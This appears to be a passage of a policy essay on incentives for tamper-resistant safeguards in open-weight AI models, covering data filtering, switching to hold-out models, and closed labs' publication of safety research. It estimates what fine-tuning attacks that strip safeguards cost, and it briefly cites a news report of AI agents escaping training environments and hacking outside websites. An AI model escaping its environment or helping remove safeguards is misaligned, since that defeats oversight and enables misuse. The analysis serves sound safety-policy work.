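The provider gains from its safety work only through the fees. It has already spent the money when the bargaining starts, and each firm negotiates alone. If the fee is a flat subscription and the firms are still adding safety data of their own, the provider's best choice is

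n = (m × φ × ρ × λ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where *m* is the number of firms and φ is the provider's bargaining power, the share of the gains it can keep. The symbols λ and λ_p are the costs of one example to a firm and to the provider. The level that would maximize the industry's profit has the same formula without φ. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

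Together, the firms would pay for more investment by the provider, but they can't arrange this when each bargains separately. In this range, the firms waste effort because each repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The products can also end up less safe if the best level for the industry is above the firms' own target. The provider invests even less when it charges by the token than when it charges for a subscription.

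### What changes when the model is free

Tsoy built the model for paid access and ordinary accidents, so only some of its assumptions carry over to open-weight models.

| Assumption | Does it fit free downloads? |
|---|---|
| The provider pays nothing when a product causes an accident | Mostly, because the developer has even less control over how people use the model |
| The provider's safety work helps every firm that uses the model | Yes, until someone removes it |
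| Firms pay the provider for access | No, so the developer's return has to come from elsewhere |
| Safety work never makes the model less useful | No for filtering, which removes some useful knowledge |
| Users want safety and add to it | No for misusers, and ordinary users may weaken it by accident |
| Accidents are modest and become rarer with more safety data | No for the rare and severe misuse that tamper resistance is meant to prevent |

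The missing fee makes the biggest difference, because a developer that charges nothing keeps none of the value its safety work creates for users. This is like setting φ to zero in the formula, which then gives no safety work beyond the baseline. That result is too pessimistic about refusal training, which open-weight developers do pay for because it also makes their models more attractive and protects the services they sell. It may be about right for resistance to deliberate tampering.

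The last two rows of the table matter almost as much. In Tsoy's model, the people who build on an AI model are harmed when it behaves badly, so they create demand for safety. Someone who strips out a model's safety training to plan a crime isn't harmed, and the victims aren't part of the market. An extension of Tsoy's model that counts harm to consumers changes the best level of investment, but not the firms' or the provider's incentives.

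Tsoy considers open weights in an appendix, but only as an alternative for firms that can't agree on a fee. A free model of equal quality lowers the fees and leaves investment unchanged. A firm that switched to it would get no extra safety work from a provider, so total safety would generally be lower. Tsoy doesn't explain there why anyone would publish the free model or what safeguards its developer would choose.

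According to another appendix, if a regulator split the existing liability for accidents between the provider and the firms, nothing would change, because the provider would recover its share through higher fees. An open-weight developer has no fee to raise, so liability would probably be a heavier burden for it than for a closed provider, if a court could connect the harm to the model.

### Three kinds of developer

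Whether the inequality holds depends on the developer. The table below compares a large company and a start-up, each deciding whether to filter the data for a $50 million pretraining run. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reputation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Legal exposure | 2 | 0.5 |
| Risk of a ban | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Total gain** | **9** | **4** |
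| Compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineering time | 1.5 | 1 |
| Lost ability, including the risk of a spoiled run | 3 | 3 |
| Lost customization | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **6** | **5.5** |

The large company adopts the filter and the start-up doesn't, although the filter costs them almost the same.

**A large company may give models away to support its other business.** Özcan and colleagues suggest that some developers publish weights to turn an AI capability into a cheap commodity, which encourages others to build on it and can raise demand for the developer's other products. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, which users of its models need. Such a company has a well-known name, lawyers and other products that a scandal could hurt. It can also spread the engineering work over many releases. Its main worry is popularity, because a model few people use doesn't help the rest of the business.

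But a large developer won't necessarily adopt the method. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework didn't commit the company to publishing one. If a company that prominent felt little pressure to publish an assessment, it may also feel little pressure to filter. The reputation term in the table could easily be 1 instead of 4, and the total gain would then only equal the cost.

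A start-up competing on capability needs its model to look strong against rivals, and a failed training run could make it miss a whole product generation. It also has fewer other products to protect. Filtering is least attractive to such a company, unless it needs a safeguard to justify the release.

Z.ai developed the framework by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and three Z.ai staff helped write it. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. It permits full release only for green models, whose remaining risk must be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A developer that followed this rule would benefit from a filter that survives tampering, because the filter could move a model from yellow to green.

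The framework also calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available now. Z.ai has therefore endorsed the view that filtering works and has little downside, but this doesn't commit the company to filtering its own data. GLM-5.3 reused an existing base model, so Z.ai's next base model will be a better test of whether filtering is worthwhile for the company.

A small team that fine-tunes someone else's model can't filter pretraining data without paying to train a new model from scratch. It could instead use a defense designed for finished models, but few of those have held up.

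A small team mainly chooses which model to start from. If it picks a filtered base model, it gets the protection for free. If it needs the knowledge that was filtered out, or if an unfiltered model scores better on its task, it picks the unfiltered one. It may then pass its version on to someone else who modifies it again. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for harm. Small teams affect adoption mainly through the models they choose, because larger developers want to build models that small teams will use.

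### The objection in general form

These cases support a broader objection to the public-good argument, which is that publishing another method gives developers another option but no reason to use it. Özcan and colleagues write that protections of this kind "may remain underutilised" without greater incentives, clearer norms about release or organized support for safety work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to open weights, similarly holds that legal mechanisms can create economic incentives that technical safeguards alone do not.

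In an older example from social media, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* argues that moderators need a reason to use even good tools for detecting low-quality posts, and that the desire for profit has sometimes prevailed. The same seems partly true of training data. Casper and colleagues describe blocking websites known for adult or toxic content as common but not standard practice, although it is one of the simplest filters a developer can apply.

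The evidence from open-weight models is less clear than the general argument. Özcan and colleagues described all the methods they had in mind, including TAR, as early-stage, so a developer that declined them may have judged correctly that they didn't work.

### Can research change the answer?

Research can reduce these drawbacks by making existing methods cheaper, more precise and less risky to use, as well as by producing new ones. Casper and colleagues treat this as part of the technical problem. They want filters that are faster, remove less harmless text and miss less hazardous text, because that would make filtering more competitive. They say much the same about tamper-resistant training, which has to remove harmful abilities without damaging useful ones.

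For the start-up in the table, 2.5 million of the 3 million dollars for lost ability comes from the 5% risk of spoiling a 50-million-dollar run. Suppose a closed lab cuts that risk to 1% by testing the filter on a model of similar size and publishing the results, including the mistakes. The expected loss from a spoiled run would fall to 0.5 million, and the total cost would fall from 5.5 million to 3.5 million. Since the start-up gains 4 million from the filter, it would now adopt it without payment, threats or a change in the law.

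A closed lab could also publish classifiers that work in many languages, or measure how filtering affects the neighboring subjects that customers care about. Token filtering is an early example of research that reduces the loss of ability, since it damaged models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

Reducing a safety method's drawbacks matters most to developers that are already close to adopting it. It makes no difference to a developer that sees no benefit, because removing drawbacks doesn't create a benefit. A company that doesn't regard a subject as dangerous, or expects never to be blamed for misuse, has no reason to accept even a small loss. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, which suggests that some developers may be in this position on cybersecurity.

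Precision doesn't help when the hazardous knowledge is itself the product. In cybersecurity, a perfect filter would remove exactly what security teams came for.

Users' need to customize models sets a similar limit. A method that blocked only harmful fine-tuning would not affect ordinary users, but it would have to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones inside weights that the user fully controls. Filtering avoids this problem for most subjects because the model remains easy to train on them. For the filtered subject, anything that makes the knowledge easier for a legitimate laboratory to restore also makes it easier for an attacker, unless the developer can tell them apart and serve the laboratory some other way.

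## How much is gained if some developers never adopt?

If some developers turn down a safety method, people who want to misuse a model can use those developers' models instead. The earlier estimate of 6.8 units of harm prevented didn't account for this. How much of that harm would still be prevented depends mainly on how many of these people would switch to a model from a hold-out, meaning a capable open-weight developer that doesn't adopt the method.

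### Best shots and weakest links

Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a charity do. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of good for which they don't. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories each develop a vaccine, everyone can use the best one, and the other nine add little. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts, as when a city wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) treats these as the ends of a range that also includes "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions matter more than high ones but the high ones still count.

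Research on tamper resistance is close to a best-shot good, because once someone has published the best filtering method, the second-best adds little and it hardly matters who did the work. A determined misuser will look for the least protected model that can do the job, so protection against that person is close to a weakest-link good.

The difference affects how much people free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free-riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, as theory predicts. This supports the public-good argument for research, since each lab has good reason to wait for another to pay. The low free-riding on weakest-link goods is less encouraging for protection than it looks, because contributing makes sense only if everyone else contributes too. One weak point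 wastes the work on the rest, so a developer that expects even one capable hold-out loses part of its reason to adopt.

### The switching calculation

The switching share, *s*, is the share of harmful use that moves to a hold-out's model when other models become protected. In the earlier invented example, *q* was 0.3, *e* was 0.5, and the sum over the five developers was 45.5 out of 100 units of harm. With switching, the formula becomes

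harm prevented = q × e × [(1 − s) × 45.5 + s × 0.24]

Users who stay with their current model count toward the 45.5, as before. All five developers must adopt the method for it to stop users who are willing to switch, because those users can otherwise move to a model without it. If the developers decide independently, the chance that all five adopt is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024, and 0.0024 of 100 units is 0.24 units.

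| Switching share (*s*) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.04 |

Research that costs 1 unit breaks even when *s* is about 0.86. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have produced the same method in time, the break-even value falls to about 0.71. So the research can be worthwhile for society even if most harmful users would switch, but not if nearly all of them would.

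The switching share also affects which developer is most worth persuading. In the example, raising A's chance of adopting by 10 percentage points prevents more harm than raising E's by the same amount until *s* passes about 0.94. This holds even though E, with a 10% chance of adopting, is the likeliest hold-out and so the obvious target in a weakest-link problem. Below 0.94, enough users stay with their current developer for A's popularity to matter more than E's reluctance.

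The 0.24 figure depends on the developers deciding independently. If something like a shared industry standard influenced them all, the chance that all five adopt could be as high as 10%, which is E's own chance of adopting. The research would then prevent 1.5 units of harm, more than it costs, even if every harmful user were willing to switch.

The formula still overstates the gain, because models that are already public are hold-outs too. A new method can protect only against abilities that today's open-weight models lack. But the formula understates the gain if the hold-out's model is weaker than the ones people leave, because those who switch to it can do less harm.

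It isn't clear which developers would hold out. Sophie, in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on American policy and biological risk, notes that Meta kept its most capable model proprietary while Chinese companies were still publishing weights. That makes Chinese developers' choices important, but it doesn't mean they would hold out, and Z.ai has already endorsed filtering in its risk framework.

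### The falling price of undoing a safeguard

A misuser who faces a protected model can undo the safeguard or switch to another model, and will probably choose whichever is easier. If a capable model without the safeguard is available, switching takes very little effort, so it hardly matters how well other models resist tampering. Otherwise, the main barrier is the difficulty of undoing the safeguard, and one pessimistic argument is that this is already easy and will keep getting easier.

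The best filtering result comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose longest fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 200 dollars at 6 dollars per GPU-hour. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these make the same result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. A safeguard must therefore cost much more than 10,000 dollars to undo on the day of release if the price of an attack is to stay above that level for some time.

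| Years of protection | Price needed today, hardware gains only | Price needed today, hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 2 | $19,600 | $176,000 |
| 3 | $27,400 | $741,000 |

To give three years of protection, the price would have to be about 140 times the $200 figure under the slower estimate and about 3,700 times under the faster one.

The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much a safeguard can deter attackers, because nobody would pay more than that to undo it. That cost is falling too. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated 10 million dollars to train. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, training it again would cost less than 100,000 dollars in a little over three years. With hardware gains alone, that would take almost 14 years. The real limit is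 probably lower, because an attacker needs only the hazardous part of what a full training run teaches.

Several of these numbers are uncertain. The 200 dollars is the most the researchers spent on an attack that the filtered models withstood, so undoing the filter with that kind of attack would cost more. A better attack could cost less, though. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that experiments on these same models may have overstated how much resistance filtering provides.

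The rate of 4.2 is probably too fast for attacks on a model that is already public. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from better model designs and better pretraining data, and an attacker working on published weights can't change either. Better fine-tuning techniques would still help, so the rate for attacks is probably between 1.4 and 4.2. The faster rate makes more sense for the ceiling, since someone training a new model can use every improvement.

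Larger models could be easier to protect because the cost of fine-tuning per token rises roughly in proportion to model size. If the number of tokens needed to undo filtering stays flat as models get larger, as it did in Glarou and Jaggi's models, an attack that costs 200 dollars at 7 billion parameters would cost about 20,000 dollars at 700 billion. That is still less than the 27,400 dollars needed for three years of protection at the slower rate, but it is fairly close.

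With Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps added, the number of tokens needed for an attack also rose with model size, so the cost of an attack should rise faster than model size. But undoing the combined method in their largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, would cost only about 20 cents at the same price for computing. Extending their trend to 700 billion parameters gives about 20,000 dollars again. That agreement is weak evidence, because the trend comes from four small models and is extended over a nearly 700-fold increase in size. The researchers also used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability, so the trend doesn't describe a single fixed method.

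Computing is only part of an attacker's costs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good hazardous text to train on could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help, and cheaper GPUs alone would not reduce either expense. If they are right, which is still uncertain, the data alone could keep the cost of an attack above 10,000 dollars for years. Expertise may be a weaker barrier than before, since AI agents are increasingly able to do the engineering work of fine-tuning.

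The 10,000-dollar threshold is also arbitrary. Anyone who can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon can also pay 10,000 dollars for computing, and for anyone who can't, the laboratory is a bigger obstacle than the safeguard. A price barrier matters more when computing is the attacker's main expense, as in hacking, but hacking is also the subject where researchers have the least evidence about whether filtering works.

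The cost argument therefore supports the conclusion that current methods can't reliably price out a well-funded group, and that a safeguard lasting a few years would be a good result. It doesn't show that better methods are impossible, and its most pessimistic figure depends on a rate of progress that probably doesn't apply in full.

### Release decisions and the least protected model

Hold-outs also affect what other developers release. Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than other models, open or closed. Thinking Machines used the same reasoning for Inkling.

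This reasoning is sensible for a single decision. If a misuser can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm and denies everyone else the benefits. But risk can build up when many developers reason this way in turn. Suppose each accepts a release up to 10% riskier than the riskiest open-weight model available. Seven releases that each use the full 10% would almost double the risk.

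In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly criticize the gpt-oss decision. They call the comparison with existing models "a moving target" and object that OpenAI made it under an internal framework without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Each release could then become part of the next developer's baseline.

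Marginal-risk reasoning weakens the incentive to adopt a safeguard. A start-up might accept the cost of a filter if it needed one to justify a release, but once a hold-out has released a similar model without one, the start-up can argue that its own unfiltered model adds little risk. The least protected capable model then sets the standard for everyone, even developers who would have been willing to do more.

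If every leading open-weight model were protected, the same reasoning would favor protection, because the first unprotected release would add a great deal of risk and its developer would have a hard time claiming otherwise. Marginal-risk reasoning therefore tends to preserve the status quo. Early adoption by several leading developers is more valuable than the formula suggests, because it changes what later developers compare their releases against.

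Developers don't have to rely on marginal risk alone. Thinking Machines calls the finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, ease of customization or accessibility would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Under Z.ai's framework, the test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and another company's release doesn't lower that standard. These commitments only matter if a company follows them when a rival has already released a more dangerous model.

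### Could better safeguards encourage riskier releases?

Even developers that adopt a method may take more risk because of it. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers who feel safer in seat belts may drive a little faster, which usually cancels some but not all of the safety gain.

Robert Trager and four co-authors studied the same effect among competing AI companies, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their formal model into an interactive tool. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the effect with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to make many AI systems safer at little cost, and every company learns the method. Yet several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before.

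In the model, each company chooses how to trade performance against safety. A safety breakthrough lets it offer the same performance at lower risk, but competition encourages it to offer more performance at the old level of risk instead. In some cases, this cancels the entire safety gain. Total risk can also rise, though only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

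A company can't respond this way if it is already at the limit of the performance it can afford, so the whole safety improvement goes to reducing risk. Small improvements therefore reduce risk most at companies that care little about safety, since they already push performance as far as they can. At more cautious companies, only a large improvement is sure to reduce risk.

An open-weight developer that publishes the strongest model it can build, whatever the danger, has little reason to adopt a safeguard. If it did adopt one, the full benefit would go to lowering risk, because the safeguard wouldn't lead it to release a stronger model. A cautious developer is more likely to adopt a safeguard, but also more likely to respond by releasing a stronger model, which would offset some of the benefit. Thinking Machines, for example, has said it expects to release stronger models as its safeguards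 improve.

That response isn't necessarily bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts up to 10 units of harm from a release. If a new method halves the harm, the developer can publish a model that would otherwise cause 20 units. Harm stays at 10, and users get a better model. But if the developer overestimates the method and it prevents only a quarter of the harm, the stronger model causes 15 units, which is worse than if nobody had invented the method. Outside testers have often found defenses weaker than their designers claimed, so tamper-resistance research could realistically backfire this way.

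There is little evidence that companies behave like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another formal model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and stop if it is high, so a safeguard that lowers the risk could also remove a reason for restraint. But this is also theory, and neither model is specifically about open-weight releases.

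*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental evidence. It tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mostly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drives unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, developers that trail their rivals will cut corners whether or not a safeguard exists. That would make risk compensation a smaller worry, because it depends on people noticing that the risk has fallen. It would also mean that better safeguards do little to restrain a developer that is behind, as most open-weight developers are relative to closed labs.

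### Harm that doesn't depend on a hold-out

The weakest-link argument applies best to determined misusers, but some people misuse whatever model they already have, such as one built into an app or the only one that runs well on their laptop. Downloading another model is easy, but someone acting on impulse may not bother. The altered models on Hugging Face show that plenty of people do bother, but not how many others would give up.

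A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and accidentally weakens its refusals isn't looking for a less safe model, so it wouldn't switch to another developer's to get one. If the safeguard had survived the fine-tuning, the company would have kept it, whatever other developers had done.

The table divides the 100 units of harm among three groups, again with invented numbers, and applies the formula to each.

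| Source of harm | Units of harm | Switching share | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 20 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Casual misuse | 40 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Determined misuse | 40 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 0.56 | 3.0 |

The research prevents 3 units of harm and is still worth its cost of 1. But almost none of the benefit comes from stopping determined misuse, including the bioweapon and cyberattack scenarios that people usually cite to justify studying tamper resistance.

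Filtering probably helps less with accidents than the accident row implies. A company that weakens its chatbot's refusals is more likely to end up with rude or irresponsible answers than with instructions for a weapon, and filtering does little about rudeness. Preventing accidents requires refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning. This should be easier than resisting an attacker, since nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. A closed lab that took the hold-out problem seriously could reasonably put more of its effort into making refusals durable in this way.

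The case for imperfect safeguards is stronger for casual misuse. A filter that takes 200 dollars and a day's work to undo won't stop a criminal organization, but it will probably stop many people who would otherwise have needed only one download. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that each safeguard they discuss is imperfect but helps reduce harm or increase information.

### What a delay is worth

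The formula also leaves out the benefit of delay. Suppose the leading open-weight developers protect their next models and a hold-out needs six months to match them. Even if every misuser switches to the hold-out's model once it exists (a switching share of 1), the safeguard will have postponed the new danger by six months.

Delay is useful if other defenses improve in the meantime. Software companies can fix flaws that new models can find. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that controls on physical steps, such as DNA synthesis and specialized equipment, depend much less on whether models are open or how well their safeguards work. Once such controls are in place, it matters less that someone eventually undoes a filter. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model its developer holds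 back today can become less risky as the world changes.

A delay of this kind depends on the adopters being ahead of the hold-outs. They may not be, since GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in UK AISI's cyber tests and didn't refuse such work. If the leading developer is a hold-out, protecting the models behind it causes no delay. If the leaders adopt and the hold-outs trail by six months, the same method could provide a six-month delay with each new generation of models, as long as the hold-outs don't catch up.

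## Would closed labs pay for this research and publish it?

In the earlier invented example, a closed lab that paid 1 unit for tamper-resistance research got back only 0.34 units, its 5% share of the harm prevented. It would fund the research alone only if its other benefits were worth at least 0.66 units. The research might protect the lab if its weights leaked, make its fine-tuning services safer, or prevent a disaster that would hurt every AI company. Some closed labs also publish open-weight models of their own. A lab has to weigh these benefits against the help it gives competitors, the hazards of publishing, and other uses of its money and staff.

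### What a lab would get back

Deep safety training would do little to protect a closed lab's model from a well-funded thief, who could undo the safeguard or sell access to the model. It would help more if the weights leaked to the public. Most people downloading them from a file-sharing site would have small budgets, and a safeguard that costs a few hundred dollars to undo would stop some of them.

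A lab that sells fine-tuning already has cheaper ways to protect its models than deep safety training. It can screen customers' data, test the finished model, and use Qi and colleagues' method of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer. Deep safety training would add most where the lab has promised not to look at a customer's data.

Deep methods may be more valuable to a closed lab in models that nobody has tampered with. A customer can trick a model into answering a request it was trained to refuse, but can't extract knowledge the model never had. Roland and colleagues' removable modules would also let a lab reserve the complete model for vetted customers. But these benefits give a closed lab reason to fund only part of the research. It needs to know what customers can get out of a model by prompting it, but its own products give it little reason to test what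 happens after thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which an open-weight developer also needs to know.

The motive of protecting the whole industry has a precedent in nuclear power. Trout explains that customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one company's product, so careless companies benefit from the care of others. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners realized that they were "hostages of each other". They founded an institute that inspects plants, does research and collects good practices. Their mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders, covers only the institute's members. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the plant's manufacturer and damaging details began to come out, other owners pressed for a settlement and the case ended abruptly.

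The precedent is only partly encouraging because the owners organized after the accident, with the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licenses. Nothing comparable has happened in AI, as Trout acknowledges, so the argument rests on analogy. Closed labs might gain from a disaster involving an open-weight model, because customers might move to monitored services and governments might restrict the labs' free competitors. Even a lab that doesn't want open-weight models banned might therefore feel less urgency about preventing such a disaster.

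### When a closed lab also publishes weights

"Closed lab" is an imprecise label, since OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models. A lab that does this recovers part of the benefit of the research, because it decides whether its own open models use the method. Suppose the lab in the invented example is also developer D, whose models are involved in 10 units of harm. Suppose also that it is certain to adopt its own method, and that it bears half of the harm from its own models through lost reputation and legal costs. The research then prevents 1.5 units of harm from D's models on average, which is worth 0.75 to the lab. The lab's 5% share of the harm prevented elsewhere adds about 0.33, for a total of 1.08, just above the cost of 1.

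Half is probably too high, because a developer can rarely be tied to a particular misuse of published weights. The example still shows how much an open release can change the decision to fund. It also shows why such a lab might not publish the method, since it gets the 0.75 even if it keeps the method secret. Publishing adds only the 0.33, minus whatever the lab loses by helping rivals.

OpenAI's behavior fits this account fairly well. It developed its worst-case fine-tuning test for the gpt-oss release and published the test along with the discouraging result about its filter. Anthropic's behavior is harder to explain. It doesn't release Claude's weights, so it has less to gain than OpenAI or Google. Yet its staff or fellows helped write published papers on filtering documents, filtering tokens, masking gradients and building removable modules.

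Incentives therefore don't explain everything labs do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when they began. They left values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow. The Anthropic papers also mostly used small models, so they cost far less than a full-scale test would.

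Published safety research can improve a company's reputation too. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that experts and former government evaluators think the two companies' warnings about AI also help them win public favor and influence how others oversee them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab with these aims has some reason to pay for safety work that people notice, but less reason to pay for years of testing filters in several languages.

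### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

A safer open-weight model is a better substitute for a closed one, so a lab that paid for a new defense might face stronger competition. Publishing the details of a data filter also reveals how a lab builds its training data, which is among the things labs guard most closely.

Publishing can also help attackers. Describing the method reveals little, since anyone can guess that a biology filter targets dangerous viruses. But the labeled examples would have to stay private. Even a working classifier is risky to publish, because an attacker could run it over a large collection of papers to find the most hazardous ones. If labs published only the method and its test results, other developers would still have to build their own classifiers, which is expensive.

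The same researchers could work on the lab's own models, where the problems are urgent. The Associated Press described AI agents from leading labs that had escaped their training environments and hacked into outside websites, and an OpenAI spokesperson told it that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Such a lab would struggle to justify moving scarce staff to a weakness in other companies' models. It might be right to keep them on its own, because the most capable models are closed, and a serious failure in one of them could do more harm than misuse of a weaker open-weight model.

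### What labs keep to themselves

A closed lab's safety research helps open-weight developers only if the lab publishes it. The most detailed discussion of whether labs do is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a participant in a safety research training program. The author is confident that leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why, and thinks ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most of it.

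The post collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen wrote of OpenAI's safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extreme risks, though he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met such pushback on several projects. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer environment, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. These accounts are anecdotal, and the people who answered may not be typical.

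The author calls withholding research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". A lab might hoard a method that makes its chatbot more reliable, because business customers pay for reliability. According to the post, Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. A lab has less reason to hoard research on tamper resistance, because customers who can't access the weights don't pay for it. For the same reason, labs are unlikely to fund that research.

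Other motives in the post apply better to tamper resistance. A lab that finds a method too expensive to use may prefer not to publish it, because critics would ask why its own models don't have it. A lab whose filter fails may also prefer not to publish, because it would be reporting a problem without a solution. Labs with these motives would tend to hide failures, which another developer most needs to know about before spending millions of dollars on a training run.

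Google DeepMind's reported limits apply to research in general. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former researchers also told the newspaper that the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models, including on safety. A six-month delay would matter for open-weight safeguards because open-weight models trail closed ones by only about that long. But the reports don't include a count of the safety papers that the rules delayed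 or stopped.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that nobody outside knew the details of their methods, how they tested them or how well they worked. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss filter and Anthropic's papers have since provided a few of those details. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes, and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

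Labs are also negotiating over what outsiders may publish about them. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' findings because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic then gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, has a lower tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish. An evaluator in that position could learn how well a lab's biology safeguards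 work but be unable to tell other developers.

The leading closed labs disclose more about their safety work than the open-weight developers who would use their methods, even though those developers publish their weights. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on information sharing in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. The grade combines ten indicators and doesn't measure research papers alone.

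### How much of the published research is relevant

Delaney and colleagues tried to measure what labs publish by collecting every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and looked for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and sorted each into one category.

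| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Explaining models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| All others | 9 |

Unlearning, the category closest to tamper resistance, had two papers in two and a half years. The largest category, human feedback, had the clearest commercial benefit because it also makes a model more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected labs' research to respond to incentives from reputation, regulation and usefulness. Unlearning was not among the three areas they said labs had neglected and would probably continue to neglect without outside funding.

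The 2024 study's count of 80 papers is out of date, because most of the filtering papers came later. It also missed unpublished work and anything that labs shared in other forms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%). Companies concentrated on testing and alignment, and published little on risks that arise after deployment. The safety and reliability category is much broader than the 2024 study's, so the rise from 80 papers to 255 doesn't show that labs are publishing more. The totals also don't show how many papers dealt with tampering.

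### Other funders

If closed labs won't pay enough, governments, philanthropists and open-weight developers might. These funders differ in how much money they have, how much they depend on the labs, and whether they can support a large training run.

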